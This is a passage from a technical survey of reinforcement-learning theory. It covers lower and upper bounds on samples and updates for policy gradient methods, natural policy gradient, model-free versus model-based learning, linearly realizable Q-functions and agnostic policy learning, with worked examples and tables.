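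They also tested a neural-network version of PC-PG on a lock with ten actions and two branches. The first action selects a branch, and the agent receives a reward of 5 at the end of one branch and 2 at the end of the other. Each correct action gives a reward of −1/H, while a wrong action gives 0 but leads to a dead end. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and with PPO plus the novelty bonus RND from the previous section. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each method succeeded.

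| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO fails both because the reward is rare and because the penalties for correct actions, like those in DeepSea, teach it to enter a dead end quickly. A maze experiment by Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues isolates the effect of having no reward. PPO's gradient is then zero, and the share of the maze it visited stayed roughly constant over ten million steps, while PC-PG quickly reached much more of the maze.

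PPO with RND usually found the end of one branch. Its policy then became almost deterministic and stopped visiting the other branch, so it earned the larger reward in only about half the runs. A single policy can lose the ability to reach a region when it learns to go elsewhere. PC-PG avoids this because it keeps earlier policies in its cover, and they continue to supply starting points in both branches.

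## Policy gradients that are slow even when every state is visited

If episodes can start in any state, projected gradient ascent needs only polynomially many updates. That method changes the action probabilities directly, whereas most programs change softmax parameters, for which starting in any state does not guarantee a polynomial number of updates. Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches an optimal policy under this starting condition, and conjectured that it could take exponentially long. Li and colleagues, whose result on exact gradients appeared in the first section, proved that it can take even longer.

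Their theorem gives the method nearly every advantage:

- It receives the exact gradient at every update.
- The first policy chooses uniformly among the actions, of which no state has more than three.
- Episodes start in each of the |S| states with equal probability, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is at most |S|.

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor γ is above 0.96, and the step size η is below (1−γ)²/5. If |S| is at least a constant times 1/(1−γ)⁶, there is an MDP on which the method needs at least

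(c/η) · |S|^(2^(c′/(1−γ)))

updates before its average error over all states falls to 0.07. Here c and c′ are positive constants. The power to which |S| is raised itself grows exponentially with the discounted horizon.

### Rare actions have small gradients

With softmax parameters, the derivative of the expected reward is

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1−γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a. A covering start keeps d(s) away from zero, but π(a | s) can still become tiny. The gradient then almost vanishes even if a is much the best action.

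Policy gradients can be slow even with a single state. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. Under gradient flow, the better action's probability takes about 54 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, 506 from 0.1%, and 500,000 from one in a million. For a small starting probability p, the time is roughly 1/(2p).

A uniform first policy prevents this in a problem with a single state. Mei and colleagues proved that the probability of the best of K actions then never falls below 1/K, and that the error after t updates is at most 5K²/t. With three actions, 643 updates are enough to bring the error down to 0.07. An uneven first policy does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, the three actions start with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, and the first action, which is the best, initially becomes less likely. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that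 the best action started at 0.05, its probability rose from the beginning.

In a problem with many states, policy gradient training can turn a uniform policy into an uneven one. An optimal action may be a poor choice while the agent still acts badly in later states. The gradient then correctly lowers the action's probability, and has to raise it again from a very low level once the agent acts better in those states.

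### A chain in which the right action first looks wrong

Li and colleagues built their MDP around this effect. It contains a chain of states numbered up to H, where H is proportional to the discounted horizon, and the agent moves down the chain towards state 1. In each state from 3 upwards it has three actions, which can be called "stop", "continue" and "gamble":

- "Stop" earns about 1/2 and ends the task.
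- "Continue" earns nothing and leads towards the state one place lower. On the way the agent passes an intermediate state, where it can again stop for about 1/2 or go on.
- "Gamble" earns about 1/2 and usually ends the task, but with a small probability it leads towards the state two places lower.

States 1 and 2 are each a large group of identical states. In each of these states, one action earns almost 1 and the other loses almost 1. The best policy continues all the way down and collects nearly 1.

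At the start, however, the agent chooses between its actions with equal probability in states 1 and 2, so reaching them is worth 0 on average. Continuing from state 3 is worth about 1/4, because the agent then stops at the intermediate state half the time and otherwise reaches state 2. Stopping at state 3 is worth 1/2. Stopping is also worth more than continuing in every state further up, so the gradient lowers the probability of "continue" in every chain state.

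The remaining states determine how fast these changes happen. Large groups of them lead straight into particular chain states, so the agent visits the chain often and quickly unlearns "continue" there. Each state in groups 1 and 2 gets only about 1/|S| of the visits, so learning the right action there takes on the order of |S|/η updates.

The agent can get a reward in every chain state by stopping, and in states 1 and 2 even choosing by coin toss gets nearly the largest reward half the time. The problem is also easy for a planner. Computing exact gradients requires knowing the transitions and rewards, and with the same knowledge, the Bellman equation would give the optimal values for γ = 0.99 after fewer than 40 sweeps through the states. The exponential number of updates comes from how softmax policy gradient uses this knowledge, not from difficulty finding a reward.

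Learning the states in a better order would help. For tasks with a fixed horizon, *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) uses softmax policy gradients to train the last step first, then the step before it, and so on. Because all later steps are already fixed, the best action at each step stays the same throughout that step's training. With A actions and a uniform start, its probability never falls below 1/A. The proof for training all steps simultaneously gives no explicit bound of this kind.

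### From one state to the next

Suppose it takes t updates to learn the state two places down the chain, in units that absorb the constants and the step size. During that time, the weight exp θ of "continue" falls to about t^(−1/2). "Stop" is slightly better than "gamble" until the lower state is learned, and slightly worse afterwards. "Gamble" therefore takes over, and the weight of "stop" sinks to roughly the level of "continue". The three parameters in a state always add up to zero, so the weight of "gamble" must be about t. The probability of "continue" is then

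t^(−1/2) / t = t^(−3/2).

For t equal to one million, this is one in a billion. By now continuing is the best choice, but its recovery takes time proportional to one over its probability, or about a billion units. Li and colleagues' precise statement is that the time to learn state s is at least of order

√η · (1−γ)² · (time for state s − 2)^1.5.

The table applies this formula, ignoring constants, for γ = 0.99, 10^12 states and a step size of 2 × 10^−5, the upper end of the allowed range.

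| State in the chain | Updates to learn it | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^16 | |
| 3 | 5 × 10^18 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 × 10^21 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 9 | 8.9 × 10^32 | 5.6 million |

The last column grows from row to row, whereas it would stay constant under exponential growth. For this γ the construction allows up to 18 chain states, and state 17 would need about 10^115 updates.

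The chain is a negligible part of the state space, so slow learning there would hardly affect an average over all states. Li and colleagues therefore also gave the states that lead into the chain a choice between two actions, one that enters the chain and one that usually stops for a moderate reward. These states make up more than a third of the total, and the values of over 90% of them stay at least 0.22 below optimal until the algorithm has learned the chain state they lead to.

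The constants affect how literally one can take such numbers. Li and colleagues call them uninformative and leave them out of the theorem, but a rough calculation from the conditions in their proof shows that it requires more than 10^46 states even for γ = 0.96. Nobody optimised these constants, so slow learning may well begin on far smaller problems, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

### Other step sizes and other formulas for the policy

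The step sizes up to this limit include all those for which earlier work had guaranteed convergence. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu, Li and Wei (2024) proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/k after k updates for any constant step size, including those above the limit. This is compatible with slow convergence because the bound also contains the factor 1/κ², where κ is the smallest total probability that the policy gives to the optimal actions in any state during training. If κ is one in a billion, the factor is 10^18.

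Li and colleagues left open whether step sizes that change during training could avoid the problem. Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, set each step size with a line search, which tries a large step and shrinks it until the objective improves enough. One version reduces the dependence on the target error ε from 1/ε to log(1/ε). The guarantee still depends on the square of the smallest optimal-action probability, so it doesn't rule out exponentially many updates on the chain.

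Replacing the softmax has a clearer effect, as the polynomial guarantee for projected gradient ascent shows. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) keeps unconstrained parameters but replaces the exponential function with a power. Suppose an action's parameter lies 20 below the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The action keeps e^(−20) of its reference probability under the softmax, or about one part in 500 million, but 1/121 under one of the paper's formulas.

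Labbi and colleagues combine this formula with a matching penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough for tabular problems in which every state can be a starting state. The same analysis of the softmax with an entropy term gives only an exponential upper bound. That bound doesn't prove that entropy fails, but they write that no polynomial guarantee is known for it.

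Another approach is to keep the softmax and change the update. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each gradient term according to the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). This strengthens updates towards good actions that have become rare and weakens the effect of rare bad ones. For problems with a single state, they proved that in a limiting case of the method, the time to escape a nearly deterministic bad policy grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. For tabular MDPs, they proved only an asymptotic convergence rate of 1/t.

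### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient changes each softmax parameter θ(s, a) by η A(s, a)/(1−γ), which omits both small factors in the derivative, d(s) and π(a | s). In the two-action example, the probability of the better action rises from 1% to 50% in 4.6 units of time instead of 54. Starting from one in a million, it reaches 50% in 13.8 units instead of 500,000.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that after T exact updates from a uniform policy, the error is at most

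log A / (ηT) + 1 / ((1−γ)² T).

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, between an optimal policy and the current one. Each update reduces this divergence by η times the remaining error, apart from a correction bounded by the policy's improvement. The divergence starts at no more than log A and can't become negative, and the policy's value can improve by at most 1/(1−γ) in total, so the sum of the errors over all T updates is bounded. Since the value never decreases with an update, the last policy is at least as good as the policies are on average.

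For a large enough step size, this gives the previous section's limit of 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. On Li and colleagues' MDP with γ = 0.99, the natural gradient therefore reaches an average error of 0.07 within about 570,000 updates, after rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

This speed requires exact advantages, even in states that the current policy almost never visits. Agarwal and colleagues also bounded the error for an agent that has to estimate them from samples. Their bound contains the term

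√( 4Aκ′ε_stat / (1−γ)³ ),

where ε_stat is the error from fitting the values to a finite sample. The factor κ′ measures how poorly the training data cover the states that a good policy visits. If a uniform policy collects the data on the two-action, 20-step lock, it reaches the last state in one episode out of 524,288, and κ′ is of that order. A starting distribution that covers the states would keep κ′ moderate, but Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind assume that the exploration has already been done.

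### Exact and estimated gradients

Sampling can make the natural gradient fail even when there is only one state. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that tries one action per update, divides the reward by the action's probability, and adds η times the result to that action's parameter. This estimate is correct on average. But all rewards are positive, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely, and the agent may stop trying the others.

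Suppose one action earns 1, the other earns 0.5, and η is 1. If the agent tries the worse action first, that action's probability rises from 50% to 73%, then to 84% after a second try and 91% after a third. Overall, the chance that the agent never tries the better action is about 24%. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that the sampled natural gradient settles on a suboptimal action with positive probability, while sampled softmax policy gradient converges to the best action in probability. With exact gradients, the natural method is faster. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports a similar failure with a fixed negative baseline, and finds that larger step sizes make it more likely.

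This complicates Li and colleagues' suggestion that their theorem helps explain the success of PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), both of which build on the natural gradient. The comparison behind that explanation holds for exact gradients, but PPO and TRPO estimate theirs from samples. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that, without outside information about which actions are best, a sampled method can't both converge faster than 1/t and be certain to reach the optimum.

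Sampled softmax policy gradient can also do badly in a single state. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a continuous-time version of the method on a problem with one best action, a second that is worse by a small amount Δ, and many others that are worse by 1. By the time the clearly bad actions have become unlikely, the policy can give the second-best action much more probability than the best. Unless the learning rate is as small as order Δ², the expected regret over n rounds is of order nΔ, about what the agent would lose by choosing the second-best action every time. For Δ = 0.01, avoiding this requires a learning rate of 0.0001, up to constants.

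## Large state spaces: what defeats every algorithm and what defeats only model-free ones

Some algorithm can solve each of the locks and chains in the earlier sections with polynomially many samples, because they have few enough states to track. When the states are images or long histories, there can be exponentially many. Some problems of this kind need more than polynomially many samples whatever the algorithm, and others only when the algorithm is model-free.

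### A tree with one better leaf

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that no algorithm can solve quickly. An agent makes H − 1 choices among K actions, and its state is the list of actions it has taken so far. Different action sequences therefore lead to different states, and the possible episodes form a tree. At the end of an episode, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 at every leaf except one, where it is 1/2 + ε.

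The problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, a single decision among many options with unknown average rewards, and it has K^(H−1) options. Unlike on the combination lock, the agent learns nothing on the way down, because each state is only a record of its own actions. For ε below about 0.35, any algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong leaf on some tree of this kind, unless it plays at least

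K^(H−1) / (72ε²)

episodes. The factor 1/ε² comes from the noise. The average of n fair coin tosses typically misses 1/2 by about 1/(2√n), so a bias of 0.1 becomes visible only after dozens of tries at the same leaf. With two actions, 20 choices and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.46 million episodes. With 50 choices it is 1.6 × 10^15.

Estimating the transitions doesn't help, because in Sun and colleagues' proof the learner already has the complete list of K^(H−1) possible models, which differ only in which leaf is better.

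The polynomial guarantees for tabular problems still hold, but the tree has exponentially many states, about a million for 20 binary choices. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound that covers both cases. If a learner has to find the best policy in a class Π, then in the worst case it needs on the order of

min{ A^H, |Π|, |X|·A } / ε²

samples, where |X| is the number of states. Each of the three terms corresponds to a simple method that achieves it, up to logarithmic factors. A tabular algorithm needs about |X|·A/ε² samples. Trying every policy in turn needs about |Π|/ε². The third method plays uniformly random actions and estimates the value of a policy from the episodes that happen to agree with it at every step. Such episodes make up a fraction A^−H of the total, so this takes about A^H/ε² samples. On a 20-step lock, |X|·A is only 42. On the tree all three terms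 are exponential in H, and random exploration is about as good as any other method.

### States seen only through their values

Both model-based and model-free algorithms fail on the tree, so it doesn't separate the two. Proving that only model-free algorithms fail on some problem requires a formal definition of "model-free".

Theorists who study tabular problems still usually define model-free algorithms by their memory use, as Strehl and colleagues did. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and adds that nobody yet knows whether model-free algorithms can match the best model-based ones in every tabular regime.

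When the state space is large, this definition no longer distinguishes model-free algorithms from model-based ones. Black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels give 2^100 possible states, so a full table of transition probabilities for two actions would have about 3 × 10^60 entries. A neural network with a billion weights that predicts the next image is a model in the ordinary sense, but it would count as model-free under this definition because it uses far less memory than the table.

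Sun and colleagues therefore look at what the algorithm can observe. Let G be a class of functions that assign a number to every state and action, such as a set of candidate Q-functions. The *G-profile* of a state x is the list

Φ_G(x) = [ g(x, a) for every g in G and every action a ].

An algorithm is *model-free using G* if it has access to states only through their G-profiles, where a state's G-profile is the list of values that the functions in G assign to it. If two states have the same G-profile, the algorithm can't tell them apart.

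G can also contain policies, so the definition covers policy gradients as well as Q-learning. A program that adjusts the weights θ of a Q-function needs the derivative of Q(x, a) with respect to each weight. It can approximate this derivative to any accuracy from the profile by comparing the values for two slightly different settings of the weight. The definition excludes a few algorithms that most people would call model-free, including some that estimate how often a policy visits each state.

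### A hidden path that leaves a trace

Sun and colleagues' main theorem concerns a family of tasks, each with a secret sequence of d actions that are either −1 or +1. A state consists of the step number and d slots, which all start at 0. At step i, the agent's action goes into slot i. After the last choice, one forced step keeps each slot that matches the secret sequence and changes every other slot to 2. The agent earns 1 if no slot contains a 2, and 0 otherwise.

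Suppose there are two slots and the secret sequence is (−1, −1). The table lists the four possible episodes. The last two columns matter for the proof.

| Actions | Final state | Reward | Values under the four candidate Q-functions | Final state in the comparison task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1, +1 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |
| +1, −1 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |
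| +1, +1 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |

A learner that observes the final state needs only one failed episode. If it plays (−1, +1) and arrives at (−1, 2), the final state shows that the first action was right and the second wrong. With 20 slots, it can play any actions in the first episode, flip every action whose slot shows a 2, and collect the reward in the second.

A model-free learner sees the values instead. Here G contains the optimal Q-function and policy of each task in the family, so there are four candidate Q-functions, one for each possible secret. Up to the forced step, all tasks in the family work the same way, so the profile of a state depends only on the actions the agent has just taken. At the final state every candidate agrees with the reward, so the profile is all ones or all zeros. The final states (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (2, 2) have the same profile, so a model-free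 learner cannot see the difference that a model-based learner would use.

The comparison task in the last column makes this argument exact. It is identical to the original task except that every wrong sequence leads to a final state filled with 2s, so a failed episode doesn't show which actions were wrong. This is the button problem from the first section with 2^d buttons, so every algorithm needs on the order of 2^d episodes. Both tasks produce the same rewards and profiles, so a model-free algorithm behaves identically on both and needs just as many episodes on the original task.

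In Sun and colleagues' notation, the horizon is H = d + 2. They prove that for any model-free algorithm that uses this G and runs for fewer than order 2^H episodes, the family contains a task on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy whose value is more than 1/2 below the optimum. Their model-based algorithm needs only polynomially many episodes.

That algorithm starts with all candidate models. In each round it picks the remaining model that predicts the most reward and follows that model's best policy. If the reward is lower than predicted, it discards every model that mispredicted the transitions. Suppose it tries (+1, +1) in the two-slot example and arrives at (2, 2). The model with secret (+1, −1) predicted (+1, 2) for these actions, and the model with secret (−1, +1) predicted (2, +1). Only the true model predicted (2, 2), so one episode eliminates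 all the others.

OLIVE, a model-free algorithm that Jiang and colleagues published in 2017, works in a similar way but discards Q-functions whose average predicted values are wrong. After the same failed episode, it can rule out only the Q-function that predicted a reward for (+1, +1), because the others correctly predicted 0 for that sequence.

Sun and colleagues express this difference as the rank of a matrix. Each row stands for a policy that collects data, each column for a candidate, and each entry measures the error in the candidate's predictions on that data. When the candidates predict values, the rank of this matrix is the *Bellman rank*. For a secret of d actions it is 2^d − 1, because nearly every candidate needs its own episode to reveal its error. If the entries instead count the slots that a model mispredicts, every row is the same and the matrix has rank 1, since a model with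 two wrong actions gets two slots wrong whatever the agent plays. The number of samples that Sun and colleagues' algorithm needs depends on the *witness rank*, which generalises this second measure and is never larger than the Bellman rank.

The polynomial guarantee applies to all *factored* MDPs with a known structure. In a factored MDP, a state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current ones. In the hidden-path task, each slot depends only on itself, the action and the step number. The guarantee is of order d²L³HK²/ε² episodes, where K is the number of actions and L is the number of parameters that specify the transitions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for this task with ε = 1 is below 2^d only when the secret is longer than about 70 actions. Like the tabular guarantees, it covers the worst case, but the hidden-path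 task itself takes only two episodes.

### How much depends on the choice of G

Sun and colleagues point out that their definition of a model-free algorithm restricts nothing in a tabular problem. The usual class G for such a problem contains every table of values, including, for each state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the profile identifies the state exactly. This is why Q-learning with an exploration bonus can be model-free and need only polynomially many samples without contradicting the theorem.

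A slightly larger G also removes the difficulty in the hidden-path task. Suppose we add three artificial reward functions for each slot, one for each of the values −1, +1 and 2. Each function is 0 when the slot contains its value and 1 otherwise. The learner can then use the corresponding optimal Q-functions to determine what is in every slot of the final state, and the number of episodes it needs falls to a constant that doesn't depend on H. For 20 slots, this makes the class 61 times larger, but sample-size guarantees usually depend on the logarithm of the class size, which rises only from 20 bits to 26.

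Sun and colleagues argue that the smaller class is the natural one for a lower bound because it is the smallest that is sure to contain the optimal Q-function and policy. That is reasonable for a theorem, but a deep Q-network can represent a huge number of functions. If some setting of its weights gives every state a different value, the G-profile identifies every state and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore shows that no algorithm can succeed on the sole assumption that G contains the optimal Q-function and policy. It doesn't show that deep Q-learning must fail on factored problems.

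The comparison also gives the model-based learner a stronger assumption. *Realizability* means that the learner's class contains the correct answer, which for a model-based learner is a model of the entire environment. A class of models that contains the true one always yields a class of Q-functions that contains the optimal one, but the reverse is false. In the hidden-path family both classes have 2^d members, so the comparison is fair. But for a robot with a camera, a model has to predict every pixel, including the many that don't affect the reward, so a realizable class of models may be far larger than a realizable class of Q-functions.

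The polynomial bound also does not cover computing time. In each round the algorithm has to find the most promising model among those still consistent with the data, and Sun and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this.

### When the optimal Q-function is linear

Since the result depends on G, one might hope that a well-chosen function class would make model-free learning efficient. The simplest candidate is a linear one. Each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d known *features*, and

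Q\*(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

for some unknown vector θ. Only d numbers are unknown, however many states there are. In ordinary supervised learning, a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to fit such a function.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this hope fails if the linear formula is only approximately right. They again hide a reward in a tree, and they give its branches feature vectors that are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular, but about exp(γ²d/8) can fit if their inner products may be as large as γ. For γ = 0.1, about 11,000 dimensions are enough for the million leaves of a 20-step tree, and 55,000 for the 10^30 leaves of a 100-step tree.

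Let θ be the feature vector of the rewarding leaf. The product θ · φ is 1 at that leaf and at most 0.1 at all others, where the true value is 0, so the linear formula is accurate to within 0.1 everywhere. But the learner isn't given θ, so it still has to find the leaf by trying one after another. The same argument works at every level of the tree and for the Q-function of every policy. Du and colleagues conclude that an error of order √(H/d) is enough to make the problem exponentially hard, even if the learner is given all the transitions and nothing is random. The learner can reach any state it chooses, so exploration in the usual sense isn't the obstacle.

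Du and colleagues proved a similar bound for policies. Even if a linear rule picks the optimal action in every state with a clear margin, a learner can need exponentially many episodes to find it. An expert who labels the correct actions would turn the task into supervised learning, which takes polynomially many examples.

Their work left open what happens when Q\* is exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it can still take at least

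min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

samples, even with a simulator. Each state in their construction has exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular features, and one of these actions is best. At the last step its advantage over the others is exponentially small, and it grows by a constant factor with every step back towards the start. Near the start the advantage is large, but the learner would have to guess the right action among exponentially many. Near the end every action carries some information about θ, but noise in the reward drowns it. To detect an advantage of 2^−20 in a noisy reward, for example, takes about 2^40, or a trillion, draws.

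This suggests avoiding the problem by assuming that in every state the best action beats the second-best by at least a fixed amount, the *gap*. With a gap and a simulator, polynomially many samples are enough. But Wang, Wang and Kakade proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) that a learner without a simulator can still need exponentially many.

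They call their construction a "leaking complete graph". It has m states, each with a feature vector vᵢ, and any two of these vectors have an inner product between −1/4 and 1/4. An action consists of naming another state j to go to. From state i, the agent gets there with probability

p(i, j) = vᵢ · vⱼ + 1/2,

which lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Otherwise it drops into a dead end, where it stays without further reward. One state, k, is special. Naming it ends the run and pays p(i, k), while naming any other state costs p(i, j)/2.

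The optimal value of state j is vⱼ · vₖ + 1/2, because the best action is always to name k. The Q-function for naming any other state j is therefore

−p(i, j)/2 + p(i, j) (vⱼ · vₖ + 1/2) = p(i, j) vⱼ · vₖ.

The two halves cancel, leaving an expression linear in the unknown vector vₖ, with known features p(i, j) vⱼ. The special action fits the same formula because vₖ · vₖ = 1. Its value exceeds that of every other action by at least 1/16.

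An agent can learn about k only by guessing it or by reaching the last step without dropping out. At that step, the rewards for every action depend on vₖ. With 2,000 features the construction allows about six million states, so a correct guess is unlikely. An agent that hasn't guessed k reaches step 50 with probability at most (3/4)^49, or one in 1.3 million. A simulator removes the problem because the learner can start at the last step, where the reward is linear in the features and a simple regression recovers vₖ.

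| Access to the environment | Q\* linear, any gap | Q\* linear, constant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Episodes from the start | Exponential | Exponential |

The exponential entries apply to every algorithm, including model-based ones. Wang and colleagues' proof holds even if the learner knows everything about the environment except which state is special.

### Conditions that make linear learning polynomial

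The difficulty is that errors pass from each step to the previous one. A learner that works backwards fits the Q-function at step h to targets that contain its own estimates for step h + 1. If Q\* is linear but other value functions need not be, these targets are linear in the features only when the later estimates are correct. Once those estimates are slightly off, the targets may not be linear, in which case a fit to some of the states gives little information about the rest.

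One remedy is to require that the transition probabilities themselves be linear in the features, so that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

for some unknown vectors μ(s′), and that the rewards be linear too. The expected value of the next state is then linear in φ(s, a) whatever values the learner currently assigns, right or wrong. A class of functions with this property is *Bellman complete*. It is a much stronger requirement than realizability, and a fragile one. As Li notes, adding a single function to a Bellman-complete class can destroy the property, although one extra candidate should hardly make learning harder.

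Weisz et al. and Wang et al. list conditions under which polynomially many samples are known to be enough. The table gives the main ones for linear functions.

| Condition | Access to the environment |
|---|---|
| Q\* linear, transitions and rewards deterministic | Episodes |
| Q\* linear, constant gap | Simulator |
| Q\* linear, constant gap, low variance | Episodes |
| Q\* linear, constant gap, hypercontractive features | Episodes |
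| Q-function of every policy linear | Simulator |
| Transitions and rewards linear | Episodes |

Wen and Van Roy gave an algorithm for the deterministic case that acts suboptimally at most d times, however many episodes it plays. Without noise, every wrong prediction gives the learner a new exact equation for θ, and d independent equations determine it. Weisz and colleagues' hard problem also has deterministic transitions. Only the reward at the last step is random, but that noise is enough to make the required number of samples exponential.

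The two conditions in the middle of the table exclude the leaking graph. *Low variance* means that for every policy π and every step,

E[(V\* − V^π)²] ≤ C · (E[V\* − V^π])²

for some moderate constant C, where the average runs over the states that π reaches. On the leaking graph, V\* − V^π is zero in the dead end, where an agent that never names k almost always finds itself. By step 50, C would have to be at least 1.3 million. *Hypercontractivity* puts a similar limit on the features, by bounding the fourth moment of every linear function of them by a multiple of the squared second moment. It fails for the same reason, because all features are zero in the dead end. Both conditions require that whatever the agent still needs to learn show up in a fair share of its episodes.

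The exponential bound for a linear Q\* holds under either low variance or a minimum gap, but not both, since Wang and colleagues' algorithm succeeds when both conditions hold. Weisz and colleagues' problem has no variance for a deterministic policy, but its gap is tiny. Wang and colleagues' problem has a large gap but high variance. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025), which surveys these results, describes the bound as robust to variations such as low variance or a minimum gap, which is accurate for each condition on its own.

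Under stronger assumptions, a learner can tolerate small errors in the linear formula. If the formula is accurate to within ε for the Q-functions of all policies, then according to Weisz and colleagues, a learner with a simulator can find a policy within about √d · ε of the optimum in polynomial time, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, an error of 0.001 in the formula can thus become a loss of about 0.1 in the policy. Getting within a constant multiple of ε may again take exponentially many samples.

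### Learning from a class of policies alone

Policy-gradient methods need no Q-function in principle, so one can set a weaker goal. In *agnostic policy learning*, the learner receives a class Π of policies and must find one nearly as good as the best in Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal policy.

With a simulator, the number of samples this takes in the worst case depends on what Li calls the *spanning capacity* of Π, the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. Any one of those pairs could be the only one with a reward, so the learner may have to check them all. Consider a class in which each policy takes action 1 in a single state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. In an episode of 20 steps, there are at most 20 places to leave the default path, so the spanning capacity is 21, counting the default path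 itself. For the class of all binary action sequences it is 2^20, and it is also exponential for linear policies. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity isn't always enough, since Li constructs a class for which the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

These are worst cases over all environments, and an actual environment may be much simpler. One measure of simplicity is *coverability*, which is small if some distribution over states, which the learner need not know, gives reasonable weight to every state that any policy in Π visits often. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that a learner can't take advantage of small coverability. In its family of problems, the coverability is 2, there are two actions, and Π has 2^H members. A deterministic algorithm still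 needs 2^Ω(H) samples to return a policy from Π within 1/8 of the best, even with a simulator.

The hard problem is a combination lock whose states the agent can't recognise. At every step the agent is in a good state if it has followed the code so far, and in a bad state otherwise. It sees only an image, which the environment draws at random from 2^H possibilities for the good state or 2^(2H) for the bad one. No image belongs to both states, but the agent almost never sees the same image twice. It therefore can't tell at which step it went wrong, which is the information that made the ordinary lock easy.

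A simulator helps little here. An image that the learner queries at random belongs to the good state with probability only about 2^−H. The learner could also look for repeats, since the good state has fewer images, but it would need about 2^(H/2) draws to see one, or about 10^15 for H = 100.

The coverability is still small, because a distribution that picks the good or the bad state by coin toss and then draws one of that state's images covers everything to within a factor of two. The result holds even if Π is *policy complete*, meaning that for every policy in Π, Π also contains the policy that improves on it at any given step.

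On the lock with images, any learner that knows only Π fails, whatever its update rule. This result is stronger than the one for the four-action chain, which an algorithm that explored could still solve. Policy-gradient methods with polynomial guarantees, such as PC-PG, rely on further assumptions about the environment or the function class.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier algorithm for learners that have a class F of Q-functions containing Q\* and can return to any state they have already visited. Its sample size is polynomial in the coverability, H and log |F|. This does not contradict the theorem, because a Q-function for the lock has to sort all the images into good and bad, and there are so many ways to do this that log |F| is itself exponential in H.

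For policy gradients on tabular problems, a starting distribution that covers the states made the number of updates polynomial. In the agnostic setting it isn't enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a set of decoy states to the lock, which the agent can never reach from the normal start but which the starting distribution includes. The decoys respond to the same code as the good states, with the final reward reversed. An episode that starts at a later step begins in a good state with probability 1/4, in a decoy with probability 1/4 and in a bad state otherwise, where the reward is a coin toss. If the agent plays the rest of the code correctly, its chance of a reward is

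1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2,

the same as for every other action sequence. The extra starting points thus tell the learner nothing about the code, and it again needs 2^Ω(H) samples.

This proof works only if Π contains no optimal policy. It is an open question whether a covering start is enough when Π does contain one. In that case, policy search by dynamic programming, a standard method that trains the last step first and works backwards, can need a number of samples exponential in H.

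Krishnamurthy and colleagues have a positive result for a learner that has a covering start and can return to states it has already seen. The learner can revisit the same final image repeatedly and learn from the rewards whether it belongs to a good state or a decoy. It can then sort the images one step earlier by where they lead, and so on back to the start. Their algorithm, PLHR, uses this idea to build a small tabular MDP that predicts the value of every policy in Π to within ε, without any class of Q-functions or models. PLHR needs polynomially many samples whenever a small number of hidden states generate the images and the starting distribution gives enough weight to every state that can follow any action.

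## When random exploration is enough

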